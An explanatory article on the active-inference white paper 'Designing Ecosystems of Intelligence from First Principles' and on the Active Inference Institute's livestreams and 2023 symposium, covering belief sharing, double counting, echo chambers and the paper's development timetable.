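# How the Active Inference Institute discussed "Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles"

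## The white paper, the Institute and its livestreams

*Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, by Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, is a white paper on the development of artificial intelligence over the next decade and beyond. The AI company VERSES released it as a preprint through its research lab on 2 December 2022. The 20 authors expect the most capable AI to emerge from a network of many agents, including people, that share parts of their models of the world. They call the result shared intelligence. Their argument draws on active inference, a theory of perception and action developed chiefly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, the paper's first author.

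The Active Inference Institute is a volunteer-run online organisation that teaches and discusses this theory, mostly through YouTube livestreams. In August 2023 it held a symposium called "Enacting Ecosystems of Shared Intelligence", a title that combines two phrases from the white paper. The programme included several of the paper's authors.

The paper proposes a research programme and reports no new experiments. It ends with a timetable of development stages, the last eight years away. VERSES also published a plain-language version, *Executive Summary of “Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles”*, which presents a distributed network of intelligent agents as the ultimate form of AI. The authors revised the preprint in January 2024. The journal version, *Designing ecosystems of intelligence from first principles* by Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2024), appeared in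 that year's January to March issue of *Collective Intelligence*. Anyone who discussed the paper on a stream in 2023 was therefore working from the preprint.

### Active inference in outline

An agent, on this theory, never has direct access to the state of the world. It receives observations, *o*, such as the pixels from a camera, and has to work out the hidden states, *s*, that caused them. For this it needs a generative model, a probability distribution over observations and hidden states together:

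p(o, s) = p(o | s) p(s)

The first factor, the likelihood, gives the probability of each observation if a particular hidden state holds. The second, the prior, gives the probability of each hidden state before the agent has looked. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, p(s | o), which is what the agent ought to believe after looking. But Bayes' rule requires a sum over every possible hidden state, and in any reasonably complex model that sum is too large to compute.

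The standard way round is approximation. The agent holds a simpler distribution, q(s), and adjusts it until it comes as close as possible to the posterior. (In this literature a "belief" is just such a distribution, with no implication of conscious thought.) The quantity that guides the adjustment is variational free energy:

F = KL[q(s), p(s)] − E_q[ln p(o | s)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The first term, called complexity, therefore measures how far the agent has moved from its prior to explain what it saw. The second term, called accuracy, is the expected log-likelihood of the observations, which measures how well the agent's current beliefs account for the data, averaged over those beliefs. Free energy is low when the agent explains the data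 well without changing its beliefs more than necessary.

Suppose someone indoors gives rain a probability of 0.2. In their model, the pavement looks wet with probability 0.9 if it is raining and 0.1 if it is not. They look out and see that the pavement is wet. If they keep their probability of rain at 0.2, complexity is zero but accuracy is poor, and F is 1.86 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If they become certain that it is raining, accuracy is almost perfect but complexity is high, and F is 1.71. F is lowest, at 1.35, when they give rain a probability of 0.69, which is also the probability given by Bayes' rule.

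The figure of 1.35 has a further meaning. Rearranging the formula gives

F = −ln p(o) + KL[q(s), p(s | o)]

and since the divergence can't be negative, F can never fall below −ln p(o), the "surprise" of the observation under the model. In the example the model gives a wet pavement a probability of 0.26, and −ln 0.26 is 1.35. Pushing F down thus does two jobs. It brings the agent's beliefs closer to the correct posterior, and it yields an estimate of p(o), the evidence that the observation provides for the model as a whole.

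Friston and colleagues base their definition of intelligence on that second job. They propose that being intelligent means accumulating evidence for a generative model of one's sensed world, which they call self-evidencing. They apply the idea to processes that run at different speeds. Inference about the present state is fast, learning the model's parameters is slower, and choosing between models is slower still, but all three raise the evidence for the model. Much of this is not unique to active inference. In the abstract of a conference talk, Friston (2024) notes that machine-learning researchers know free energy as the evidence lower bound. (They reverse the sign and maximise it.) Active inference differs mainly in how it treats action.

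An agent can make its observations fit its model by changing its beliefs, or by acting so that different observations arrive. To choose between plans it has to score observations that it hasn't yet made, and for this the theory uses a second quantity, expected free energy. For a plan π it is commonly written as

G(π) = −E[KL[q(s | o, π), q(s | π)]] − E[ln p(o | C)]

The first expectation is information gain, which is how far the agent expects its beliefs to move once it sees the plan's outcome. The second is preference, which is how probable the plan's outcomes are under C, a distribution that encodes what the agent wants or typically encounters. Both carry a minus sign, so an agent that minimises G seeks out informative observations as well as preferred ones. Before the person indoors has looked outside, drawing the curtain has an expected information gain of about 0.25 nats, while staring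 at a blank wall has none. If they have no preference between wet and dry pavements, they will draw the curtain. In this sense, minimising G produces both curiosity and goal-seeking, and the two terms are in the same units.

The step from F to G is not automatic, though, because a large shift away from the prior raises F, while an expected shift lowers G. If F were averaged over the observations that a plan might bring, the shift would still raise the total, and an agent that minimised that average would avoid informative observations. Theorists reverse the sign by scoring the plan with the beliefs the agent would hold just before the new observation arrives, which is why curiosity follows from minimising G but not from minimising F alone.

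Preferences play the role that reward plays in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to maximise a numerical score. Friston and colleagues treat Bayesian reinforcement learning as a special case of active inference in which the agent has a very precise preference for one outcome, called reward, and is almost indifferent between the others. An ordinary creature has many preferences of varying strength, from a nearly absolute preference for not being eaten to a mild one for coffee over tea. Reinforcement learning researchers usually make agents explore by adding a bonus to the reward. G is attractive because the bonus and the reward come from one model, so the modeller doesn't have to weight one against the other by hand. The modeller still has to choose the preferences, C, and how sharply they distinguish between outcomes determines how much the agent explores.

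### The Active Inference Institute

The Institute began with a small team that shared an interest in the theory and published a paper in September 2020 on applying it to teamwork. According to Aguirre, Boik and colleagues (2023) in *The Active Inference Institute and Active Inference Ecosystem*, the team's discussions led to the Active Inference Lab, which started in 2021 and became the Active Inference Institute, a Delaware non-profit, in 2022. They describe a minimal budget, an all-volunteer staff and a chat server with around 900 people. They say they hope "active inference" will one day be as familiar a term as "machine learning".

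The Active Inference Institute's *February 2023 Newsletter* (2023) announced Daniel Friedman as that year's president and treasurer, Alex Vyatkin as vice president and Bleu Knight as secretary. Friedman and Knight also appear on the livestreams. In January 2022, for instance, they and Dean Tickles introduced a paper by the philosopher Majid Beni in *ActInf Livestream #035* (2022).

That stream belongs to the Institute's oldest format, the numbered paper discussion. A first video, marked ".0", gives background. Group sessions marked ".1" and ".2" follow, and an author of the paper often joins them. GuestStreams are talks by invited speakers and are numbered separately. ModelStreams cover models and software. The Institute also runs streams on mathematics, organisations and whole books, as well as textbook groups, quarterly roundtables and a yearly symposium. The first symposium, in 2021, had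 Friston as its guest, and the 2022 symposium focused on robotics.

According to the slides for the Active Inference Institute's *Quarterly Roundtable #4 in 2022* (2022), the organisation streamed 133 times in 2020 and 2021 combined. It streamed 87 times in 2022, according to its *December 2022 Newsletter* (2022). Aguirre and colleagues counted more than 370 by August 2023, but they included workshops and textbook groups, which explains part of the increase.

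Volunteers also transcribe the streams. They run recordings through several AI transcription tools, edit the result by hand and publish it in what they call the Active Inference Journal. The practice goes back to the 2021 symposium, whose transcript is *KJF et al 2021 ActInfLab Symposium Transcript* by Friston, Douglass and colleagues (2021). At the end of 2022 the volunteers were still working through a backlog of more than 200 streams. Titles and programme notes don't show who held which view, but readers can check this where a transcript exists.

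### Ties between VERSES and the Institute

The white paper's 20 authors all list VERSES as an affiliation, and several have been involved in the Institute's work. Friston is one of the Institute's five legal founding members, together with Friedman, Vyatkin, Knight and Ivan Metelkin. In 2023, he and Maxwell Ramstead, the paper's second author, both sat on its Scientific Advisory Board, which reviews grant proposals and advises on scientific integrity. These details come from Aguirre and colleagues, one of whom, Avel Guénin-Carlut, listed "Verses Lab" among his affiliations.

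Mahault Albarracin, another of the white paper's authors, had links with the Institute before the paper appeared. In 2022 the Institute streamed discussions of her earlier work on social scripts and released clips from them as a podcast. From July 2023 she taught on a course in active inference for the social sciences with Friedman and Guénin-Carlut, as the Institute announced on its Telegram channel. That December the podcast Active Inference Insights (2023) introduced her as Director of Product at VERSES. Conor Heins, also an author, presented pymdp, a Python package for active inference, on a ModelStream in late 2022 and returned to it with Friston in January 2023. The Institute's video notes for a later interview about collectives of agents list him as a senior machine-learning research engineer at VERSES.

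The white paper and the Institute are also connected through other research. Friston wrote a 2023 paper on evolution and development with a group that included Friedman and Knight, two of the Institute's three officers. Rafael Kaufmann, who joined the Institute's first board of directors in November 2022, was the lead author of a paper that models collective intelligence, which the white paper cites in support of its final stage. *ActInf GuestStream 114.1* covered a 2025 paper on imagination and consciousness by a group that included Friston, Ramstead, Albarracin and Alex Kiefer, who all co-wrote the white paper.

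None of this shows that VERSES chose the Institute's guests or topics. The field is also so small that some overlap is hard to avoid. Aguirre and colleagues found only 103 entries for "active inference" among the nearly 1.8 million publications in the medical database PubMed for 2022. But a speaker who praises the white paper's ideas on an Institute stream may well have helped write the paper, or work with someone who did. Agreement on these streams is therefore weak evidence that the ideas are right. An objection from a participant, or a simulation that others can rerun, is more informative.

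### The streams that bear on the paper

Around the time of the paper's release, the Institute's livestreams covered other subjects. On 7 December 2022, five days after the preprint appeared, *ActInf GuestStream #031* (2022) featured Brett Kagan and Adeel Razi discussing their work on living neurons that learned to play a simulated game. That quarter's numbered discussions covered the mechanics of classical objects (049, with Dalton Sakthivadivel, a white paper author), the sensing and regulation of the body (050) and a proof that a broad class of neural networks performs active inference (051). The next two, listed in the Active Inference Institute's *March 2023 Newsletter* (2023), covered geometric methods for statistics (052) and the prehistory of human copying (053). Friston took part in 053, which discussed two papers on palaeoanthropology.

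None of the streams that the Institute announced between December 2022 and March 2023 is known to be devoted to the white paper, and no later one has been found. The one ambiguous entry is GuestStream 035.1, which the Active Inference Institute's *January 2023 Newsletter* (2023) lists by the names of its guests, Jordan Hall and Matthew Pirkowski, without a subject. Neither man co-wrote the white paper, and their names alone are no reason to count the stream as a discussion of it. It is also a different event from Livestream #035, the discussion of Beni's paper a year earlier. Outside the Institute, the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk ran a segment under the white paper's title in an episode with Friston.

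What participants in the Institute's events said about the paper's ideas has to come instead from streams on its themes. The 2023 symposium is the most important, with Friston, Heins and Albarracin all on the announced programme. Denise Holt's talk on the Spatial Web, the addressing and modelling standard that the white paper recommends, has a published text, the Active Inference Institute's *Transcript of: ActInf GuestStream 046.1* (2023). She returned to the subject at the fourth symposium, as Holt (2024) describes in *Exploring the Spatial Web Protocol*. Other streams touch the argument at a single point: Wanja Wiese asked whether large language models could be conscious, and in *ActInf GuestStream 104.1* Tadahiro Taniguchi presented a theory of how communicating agents come to share a language. The main dated events are these:

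| Date | Event | Speakers | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GuestStream 040.1 | Wanja Wiese | Large language models and consciousness |
| 23 June 2023 | GuestStream 046.1 | Denise Holt | Active inference AI and the Spatial Web |
| 22 August 2023 | Third Applied Active Inference Symposium | Friston, Heins, Albarracin and others | Ecosystems of shared intelligence |
| 13–15 November 2024 | Fourth Applied Active Inference Symposium | Denise Holt, among others | Holt's talk: decentralised AI and the Spatial Web |

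## How the paper says agents would share beliefs

In the white paper, moving from single agents to shared intelligence depends on communication. Friston and colleagues note that the world an agent has to model usually contains other agents, which are modelling that agent in turn. Agents that want to cooperate therefore need some part of their generative models in common. They call this part a shared narrative and expect shared goals to grow out of it.

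The paper argues that AI systems have very little of this, because each one learns to divide up the world from scratch. Nearly all of them store information as vectors (ordered lists of numbers), but the paper compares vectors to sound, which can carry a language but isn't one. It also argues that English probably couldn't fill the gap without changes. It cites reinforcement learning agents that learned to write prompts for language models and often produced strings that made no sense to people. This evidence, from 2022, is fairly weak, because it shows that a language model can respond to nonsense, not that two models can't inform each other in plain English.

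### What a message has to contain

In the paper's example, someone locked in a dark room feels around, finds a tail, several legs and a trunk, and concludes that they are in there with an elephant. Six people who search together and call out what they feel will reach that conclusion sooner. Friston and colleagues add that the six are not quite the same as one brain with twelve hands. The group succeeds only because its members can fit one another's reports into the same set of hypotheses, and someone who had never heard of elephants might learn nothing from hearing "trunk".

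The paper gives no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose everyone starts with odds of 1 to 9 that there is an elephant, a probability of 10%. A touch feels leathery with probability 0.6 if the elephant is there and 0.2 if it isn't, and the touches are independent given whether it is there. Each leathery touch then multiplies the odds by 3. One brings them to 3 to 9, or 25%. A person alone who makes three leathery touches reaches 27 to 9, or 75%. Six people who make one leathery touch each and pool them multiply the odds by 729 and reach 81 to 1, about 98.8%, in the time one touch takes.

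A factor graph shows what has to pass between the searchers. Write *s* for whether there is an elephant and *o*₁ to *o*₆ for the six touches. The joint distribution splits into seven factors:

p(s, o₁, …, o₆) = p(s) p(o₁ | s) p(o₂ | s) … p(o₆ | s)

In the diagram, each factor is a node, edges connect factors that depend on the same variable, and messages travel along the edges. The message from the factor for one leathery touch is the pair (0.6, 0.2), the probabilities of that touch with and without an elephant. The message from the prior is (0.1, 0.9). Multiplying all seven pairs entry by entry and rescaling the two results to add up to 1 gives the 98.8%.

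Friston and colleagues imagine a vast graph of this kind divided into subgraphs, each of which is an agent. Messages within a subgraph are the agent's own inference, while those between subgraphs are communication, which is possible only where two agents each hold a copy of the same factor. In the dark room, every searcher has a copy of the factor about the elephant, but the position of each searcher's left hand is private. An agent in such a network could in principle draw on every agent's observations.

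The messages have to carry sufficient statistics, the numbers that fully specify a probability distribution, so they include the sender's uncertainty. "Elephant" is a poor message because the listener can't tell whether the sender is guessing or certain. "Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles" favours coarse models with discrete states partly because a distribution over a handful of states is just a short list of relative probabilities, which is easy to send. Each message also has to identify the shared factor it concerns and where it came from. The paper compares this to the brain, where populations of neurons receive spatially addressed inputs, and concludes that AI needs a spatial addressing system. It points to the Spatial Web standard, which a working group of the engineering body IEEE was then drafting as P2874. However, the analogy doesn't show that addresses have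 to be spatial, since the sender's identity would be enough for many messages.

An agent in a large network also has to decide whom to listen to. Friston and colleagues regard this problem as solved in principle, at least in the simple case. The agent picks the message with the greatest expected information gain, the same quantity that explained why the person in the earlier example drew the curtain. A searcher holding the tail learns more from the friend across the room than from the one beside them.

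However, Wu, Imani and colleagues (2026) showed in *Exact Fusion and Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Robot Active Inference* that a team wastes effort when all its robots use this rule to decide where to look. Robots that hold the same beliefs rank the same unknown as the most informative, so they all investigate it, and each credits itself with the full gain. Combining their reports afterwards can't recover what they missed elsewhere. Wu and colleagues have the robots commit to plans in turn. Each robot broadcasts the evidence it expects to collect, and the next plans as if that evidence had already arrived. With exact calculations, this method secures at least half of the information that the best joint plan would yield, and in their experiments it recovered most of the value of central planning. Treating expected evidence as if it had arrived fails for a question with a fixed list of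 answers, such as elephant or no elephant, so a robot has to work through the possible outcomes of its teammates' observations instead.

### Counting the same belief twice

After one leathery touch, a searcher could report either the support that the touch gives, which is 3 to 1 in favour of an elephant, or their updated belief, which is odds of 1 to 3 (25%). The choice matters a great deal, but the white paper describes messages as summaries of beliefs, which could mean either.

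If all six report their support, the listener multiplies the six values together and by the prior odds once, which gives odds of 81 to 1 for an elephant. If they report their beliefs and the listener multiplies those, the odds are (1/3)⁶, or 1 to 729, a probability of about 0.14%. The result makes an elephant very unlikely, even though each of the six found evidence for one and went from 10% to 25%. Each posterior already includes the prior odds of 1 to 9, so the product counts them six times.

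Wu and colleagues give the general rule that a product of *n* posteriors counts the common prior *n* times, so dividing out *n* − 1 copies of it gives the correct answer. In the dark room, this means multiplying 1/729 by 9 five times, which gives 81. Alternatively, agents can send only the evidence they have gathered since the last exchange. Wu and colleagues prefer this because the receiver doesn't have to know how many copies of the prior it has been sent, and because a lost or late message still leaves it with a valid, though less informed, belief.

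The same error can make agents nearly certain without any new evidence. If two agents both give a hypothesis 60% and then do nothing but exchange posteriors, they reach 69% after one exchange, 84% after two, and 96% after three.

In *Belief sharing*, Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues (2024) produced this effect in simulation. All six authors work at VERSES, and two of them, Albarracin and Riddhi Pitliya, also co-wrote the white paper. Their agents search a network of locations for an object. In one run, two agents started with a slight belief that the object was at location 11 or 13, and the authors stopped them from moving to gather more evidence. The agents still became more and more confident. In another run, four agents started with a strong but mistaken belief that the object was at location 1. All of them eventually went there and didn't see it, but they gave more weight to the others'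 messages than to their own observations, which the authors call self-doubt.

Both problems disappeared when the agents sent likelihoods, which correspond to the 3 to 1 in the dark room. The authors then compared the two methods over every combination of starting points and object locations, running each combination five times. Agents that shared posteriors found the object about as often as agents that shared likelihoods, and both groups did better than agents that didn't communicate. So double counting is a serious fault in some situations, but it didn't cancel out the benefit of communicating in this task.

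Sending likelihoods doesn't help if the observations overlap. If one person touches something leathery and five others repeat the report, the correct probability is still 25%, but a listener who treats all six reports as independent will arrive at 98.8%. Six people touching the same leather sofa would have a similar effect, even if nobody copied anybody. The proof by Wu and colleagues that their method is exact assumes that different robots' observations are independent given the unknown, and Çatal and colleagues likewise treat other agents as extra independent observers. An address on each message would only partly solve this. It would identify the sender, but the listener would also need to know where the evidence originated, since five people honestly repeating one report would have five different addresses.

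### Sentinels and echo chambers

*Federated inference and belief sharing* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2024) tested the white paper's mechanism most directly. Several of the white paper's authors and the Institute's Daniel Friedman took part. The team simulated three sentinels that sit back to back and watch for a visitor, who may be a friend or a predator. Each sentinel sees about a third of the horizon. None can see motion directly, and they can tell friend from foe only at close range. At every step, each sentinel broadcasts its probabilities for the visitor's location, distance and disposition, and hears the others' broadcasts but not its own.

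In the main comparison, the visitor circled the sentinels for eight time steps, moving through nine possible locations. When the sentinels could communicate, the third one worked out the visitor's location by step three. Without communication, it took until step five, when the visitor came into its own view. The first sentinel, which had seen the visitor from the start, did slightly worse at one step because it listened to the others.

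In that comparison the authors supplied the language, a fixed mapping from beliefs to signals. They then removed it. A newcomer that saw and heard the same things as an experienced sentinel learned the code almost completely in 32 episodes. Three sentinels that all started without a code had nearly identical ones after about 128 episodes, although they were still using one word for two of the nine locations when the run ended at 512. Communication made the biggest difference to a novice that understood the language but couldn't interpret what it saw. It caught up in about 64 episodes when it could hear the others, but still hadn't caught up after 512 when it couldn't.

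The sentinels share posteriors, the scheme that Çatal and colleagues found inadequate. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that a listener takes on the sender's priors as well as its evidence, and they liken the result to a "hive mind". Because a sentinel can't hear itself, it doesn't count its own belief twice, but this doesn't prevent a prior that all three hold from being counted more than once. That problem had little chance to appear in the simulation, since the sentinels start with no particular belief about where the visitor is.

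Two years earlier, three of the white paper's authors helped build a model in which listening goes wrong. Albarracin, Demekas and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Communities under Active Inference*, put 15 agents in a network loosely based on Twitter. Each agent has a belief about which of two rival ideas is true. At every step, it posts one of two hashtags based on that belief and reads one neighbour's post. It assumes a 73% probability that a hashtag matches the poster's opinion.

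The authors also gave the agents a confirmation bias. An agent expects posts to be more informative when the poster holds the correct idea, but it can judge which idea is correct only from its own beliefs. It therefore expects to learn the most from like-minded neighbours and turns to them. The same problem can affect the white paper's rule about whom to listen to, because an agent calculates expected information gain from its own model. If that model is wrong about who is reliable, the agent can follow the rule faithfully and still hear mostly what it already thinks. The white paper cites the study in a footnote as a more complex case in which agents prefer certain kinds of partner, but the study's agents are looking for information and have no preferences about what they observe.

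Albarracin and colleagues combined 15 strengths of bias with 15 densities of connection and ran each combination 100 times, with 100 steps per run. They measured polarisation as the gap, at the end of a run, between the highest and lowest probability that any agent gave to the first idea. In the sparsest networks, where any two agents had a 20% chance of being connected, groups could split at every level of bias. Denser networks split less often, but even with an 80% chance of connection, a strong bias could leave most runs polarised. Polarisation also increased when agents formed habits of reading the same neighbours. The researchers had expected less polarisation among agents that thought their neighbours' opinions could easily change, because such agents would keep checking on everybody. Instead, they found more polarisation when bias was weaker and no clear difference when it was stronger.

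Echo chambers can form without bias. In *Large networks of rational agents form persistent echo chambers*, Madsen, Bailey and Pilditch (2018) found that they formed among simulated agents that followed Bayes' rule without error, and that larger networks made them more likely. Broadcasting truthful information to the whole network reduced the echo chambers but didn't eliminate them.

Toy models like these can show that an outcome is possible and which assumptions are enough to produce it, but not how common it would be in a real network. Albarracin and colleagues built confirmation bias into their model, and neither of its two ideas is true, so it can measure agreement but not accuracy. The sentinels do have a right answer to find, but they also have honest colleagues, only nine locations to consider, and a world already divided for them into location, distance and disposition. The white paper's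 network would need agents of very different kinds to arrive at such a division themselves, which is much harder.

### Diversity, alignment and power

Pooling evidence works best when agents observe different things, and Friston and colleagues build an ethical argument on this. They reject the ant colony, with its interchangeable workers, as a pattern for networks whose members have complex models of the world. Each person has lived a different life and so knows something nobody else does. In their view, shared intelligence can emerge only from agents that are diverse in this way. They conclude that its designers have an ethical duty to protect people's individuality, and that the architecture also requires it.

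The argument doesn't fully support that conclusion. A network's need for diverse information gives its designers a reason to preserve informative differences, but it doesn't give them a reason to protect someone whose knowledge is redundant. They could also collect a person's knowledge without treating that person well. Belief sharing also tends to reduce the diversity it depends on, because agents that keep adopting one another's posteriors end up thinking alike.

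The paper places AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems' values agree with people's, under a broader ability it calls sympathetic intelligence. Agents with this ability share parts of their generative models, take one another's perspective, and understand the world in ways similar enough for them to act together. But an agent can understand someone without wishing them well, as a fraudster understands a victim. In active inference terms, a machine could infer a user's preferences accurately and still act on different ones of its own. The authors could reply that preferences belong to the generative model, so agents that share enough of the model will share goals too. In that case alignment would come from the shared preferences, and perspective-taking alone doesn't determine how a machine would acquire them, or whose it should acquire when people disagree.

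The paper is more cautious about bias and power. It expects explicit generative models to be easier to audit than today's "black boxes", because an investigator can query a model's states and retrace its inferences, but it doesn't claim that this makes the systems fair. It says that if the data encode discrimination, the resulting system will be biased whatever technology its builders use, and that existing hierarchies of power can make the harm worse. A network that monitors itself also raises the question of who has authority over it. The paper says that narrowly technical means can't resolve these concerns, and it calls for some combination of social policy, regulation and ethical norms. The dark room calculation gives another reason for concern, because in a network that exchanges posteriors, a prejudice shared by all the agents would grow stronger with every exchange.

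### The stages and their timetable

The white paper ends with five stages of development, from S0 (AI at the time of writing) to S4 (shared intelligence). The December 2022 preprint and the January 2024 revision define the stages the same way but give very different timeframes.

| Stage | What the AI can do | Timeframe in 2022 | Timeframe in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0: Systemic | Maps inputs to outputs so as to optimise a fixed measure of value or cost, as in deep learning | Already here | Already here |
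| S1: Sentient | Updates beliefs about the world and plans actions to gain information and meet its preferences | 2 years | 6 months |
| S2: Sophisticated | Plans according to what it would believe or know after acting | 4 years | 1 year |
| S3: Sympathetic | Recognises the dispositions of users and other AI systems, and takes their perspective | 8 years | 2 years |
| S4: Shared | Forms a collective intelligence with people and other AI systems | 16 years | 8 years |

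"Sentient" here means responsive to sensory impressions, and Friston and colleagues stress that it doesn't mean conscious. They equate S2 with what popular accounts call artificial general intelligence, and S4 roughly with artificial superintelligence. The line between S1 and S2 isn't sharp, because an agent that seeks information is already planning for a change in its beliefs.

For each stage, the authors also rate progress in theory, proof of principle, deployment at scale and brain-like hardware as "established", "provisional" or "aspirational". But each stage has only one timeframe, so the table doesn't show which of these levels the date applies to. Several ratings rose between the two versions. The theory behind S4 went from provisional to established, and one of the four papers the revision cites for it is the echo chamber study by Albarracin and colleagues. "Established" can therefore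 mean only that a mathematical account of collective belief exists, not that the collective will reason well.

If each version's timetable is counted from that version's date, the revision moved S3 from the end of 2030 to January 2026 and S4 from the end of 2038 to January 2032. Speakers at the Institute's August 2023 symposium had only the slower timetable.

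## The August 2023 symposium on shared intelligence

The Third Applied Active Inference Symposium took place on 22 August 2023, almost nine months after the preprint appeared. The Active Inference Institute (2023) announced presentations, workshops and roundtables in two intervals, starting at 02:00 and 14:30 UTC, each livestreamed on YouTube. Its July list had 19 speakers, of whom Friston, Albarracin and Heins had co-written the white paper.

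No transcript of the event has been found, although the Active Inference Institute's *April 2023 Newsletter* (2023) describes the journal as producing one for every livestream. There is also no known written record of what Friston argued in 2023 or what the audience asked him. For most of the other talks, the best evidence is the speaker's abstract, which shows what the speaker meant to claim but not how anyone replied.

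The organisers probably borrowed "shared intelligence" from the white paper, given who was speaking and that Friston and colleagues had used the phrase to name their proposal, but nobody is known to have said so. The organisers didn't explain the title or mention the paper in their announcements. The word "ecosystem" is weaker evidence of a link, because Aguirre and colleagues, writing three days before the symposium, used "Active Inference Ecosystem" for the people, tools and methods that surround the theory. The theme was also older than the paper. Four months before the preprint, the programme of the *2nd Applied Active Inference Symposium* (2022) included a talk by Ben White on artificial empathy and collective intelligence.

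### Experiments on neurons

Takuya Isomura of Japan's RIKEN Center for Brain Science had the most experimental support of the speakers whose abstracts mention shared intelligence. He began with a difficulty in applying the free-energy principle, the general claim behind active inference that living systems behave so as to minimise variational free energy. To apply it to cells and synapses, a researcher has to decide which neural quantity corresponds to which mathematical quantity, and Isomura works backwards from the network to identify these matches.

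He studies what he calls canonical neural networks, in which the neurons' activity and the changes in their connections both reduce the same cost function. In a 2022 seminar for Consciousness Club Tokyo, he presented a proof, developed with Hideaki Shimazaki and Friston, that a class of these networks implicitly performs variational Bayesian inference. The networks are rate-coding models, which describe each neuron by how fast it fires. Livestream 051 was about this proof, and its transcript, the Active Inference Institute's *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* (2022), covers three sessions.

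A single artificial neuron is enough to show the idea. It multiplies its input, *o*, by a weight, adds a constant, and squashes the total into a firing rate between 0 and 1:

x = σ(w·o + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Bayes' rule for a question with two possible answers has the same form, with the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in place of w·o and the logarithm of the prior odds in place of b. In the earlier example of the wet pavement, the prior odds of rain were 1 to 4, and a wet pavement was nine times as probable with rain as without. If *o* is 1 for a wet pavement and −1 for a dry one, then w is ln 9 (about 2.20) and b is ln ¼ (about −1.39). When the pavement is wet, the neuron fires at 0.69 of its maximum rate, which matches the probability of rain in that example. Someone who knew only the weight and the constant could calculate the prior and the likelihoods that the neuron behaves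 as if it held. Isomura does something similar for whole networks, whose connections change as they learn.

He also appeals to the complete class theorem, a result in statistical decision theory, to support the claim that any system that minimises a cost function can be read as performing Bayesian inference. Taken alone, that claim is weak, because it means only that some prior would make the system's behaviour rational. The prior needn't be sensible or have anything to do with the system's environment.

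The experiments were a harder test. Isomura's group had already developed a task in which cultured neurons have to infer the causes of the stimulation they receive. According to his abstract, the group combined this task with the reverse engineering and checked whether the free-energy principle could quantitatively predict how the networks would organise themselves. He considers the principle experimentally validated. Such a prediction can fail, so its success is evidence for the model of how the connections change. It is weaker evidence that neurons compute with probabilities. If the network's cost function and free energy are the same quantity under two descriptions, a researcher could make the same prediction from the cost function without any Bayesian theory.

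These experiments also involved no communication between agents, since each dish held a network making sense of its own input. On shared intelligence, Isomura planned to discuss "a possibility" of extending the method to songbirds that communicate with several others of their species. Testing the white paper's mechanism in birds would require showing that a listener's brain recovers part of what the singer believes and weighs it against the listener's own observations. Isomura mentions no such result in the abstract.

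André Bastos also reported measurements from several layers and areas of the brains of non-human primates. He linked fast gamma rhythms (40 to 100 Hz) to signals from the senses, and slower alpha and beta rhythms to top-down control. The white paper models its network on the brain's internal messages, so the finding has some relevance to how such a network might route messages. The comparison is limited, though, because the parts of a brain develop together and the paper's agents do not.

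### Simulated agents that model one another

Rafael Kaufmann was also on the speaker list. What he said there isn't known, but an earlier model of his is directly relevant to whether taking another agent's perspective makes a group more intelligent. *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence* (Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor, 2021) simulates pairs of agents in a one-dimensional world of 60 cells. The agents share one target, and each also has its own. The targets' positions change at random between runs. Each agent plans no more than one step ahead and doesn't know where it is, but it picks up an imperfect chemical signal and can observe its partner's distance and direction. One agent tracks the signal well, while the other tracks it so badly that its path looks more like a random walk.

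The researchers then gave the agents two further abilities, separately and together. The first is theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think and intend. In this model, an agent with theory of mind assumes its partner has the same goals and model of the world, and treats the partner's movements as evidence. The second is goal alignment, where an agent gives weight to the common target as well as, or instead of, its own.

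Suppose the strong agent settles five cells to the right of the weak one. If the weak agent assumes they have the same target, it can conclude that its target is five cells to the right, even though it can barely read the signal. This conclusion is correct if the strong agent was heading for the common target, but false if it was heading for its private one.

In the simulations, weak agents came close to the strong agents' performance only when they had enough of both abilities. Too much theory of mind hurt performance. In a later talk about the model, Kaufmann called this a "blind-leading-the-blind effect", which is worst when the surroundings are ambiguous, as when there are several targets.

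To measure collective intelligence, the researchers imagined 60 such pairs working on different pieces of one problem and calculated how much the whole collection reduced its free energy. With neither ability, or with theory of mind alone, the result was "okay but not great", in Kaufmann's words. Goal alignment improved it considerably, but only both abilities together brought the collection near an exact solution.

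In Kaufmann's model, understanding a partner did little for the group until the agents' goals were aligned as well, and the researchers set the strength of that alignment themselves. This weakens the hope that machines that understand people will come to cooperate with them. The model also leaves out the white paper's central mechanism, in which agents send one another their beliefs. Kaufmann's agents only watch each other move, so the simulation can't show whether messages help or whether agents would count the same evidence twice.

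Kaufmann himself calls the paper exploratory and many of its results heuristic. He says he would now do the modelling quite differently, although he thinks the results hold. The paper offers weak support for the white paper's stage S4, since pairs of agents looking for a spot on a line are very different from a collective of people and machines.

Nynke Boiten came closest to criticizing current work, though her abstract doesn't mention the white paper. She planned to review active inference models of theory of mind, and she argued that researchers often ignore the "sophistication" of theory of mind, meaning recursive beliefs such as what I think you think I will do. The criticism fits the agents in Kaufmann's model, which assume that a partner is like themselves and, as he describes them, don't form recursive beliefs.

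Boiten proposed a model of matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. One player wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. If the player who wants a match has mostly shown heads, an opponent who expects more heads will show tails. But if the first player foresees this, they will show tails too, and if the opponent foresees that, they will switch to heads. Each extra level of this recursive reasoning reverses a player's best move, so a model without recursion will mispredict any player who reasons this way.

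The game also exposes an assumption behind belief sharing, that agents have no reason to mislead one another. In matching pennies, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a player who broadcast honest probabilities for their next move would help their opponent win. The sentinels in the earlier simulation had no reason to mislead one another, but some agents in an open network would, and a listener would have to consider what a sender stood to gain from being believed. That requires the kind of recursion Boiten had in mind. In August 2023, she offered a model of the game and "some ideas" for implementing sophistication, and her abstract reports no results.

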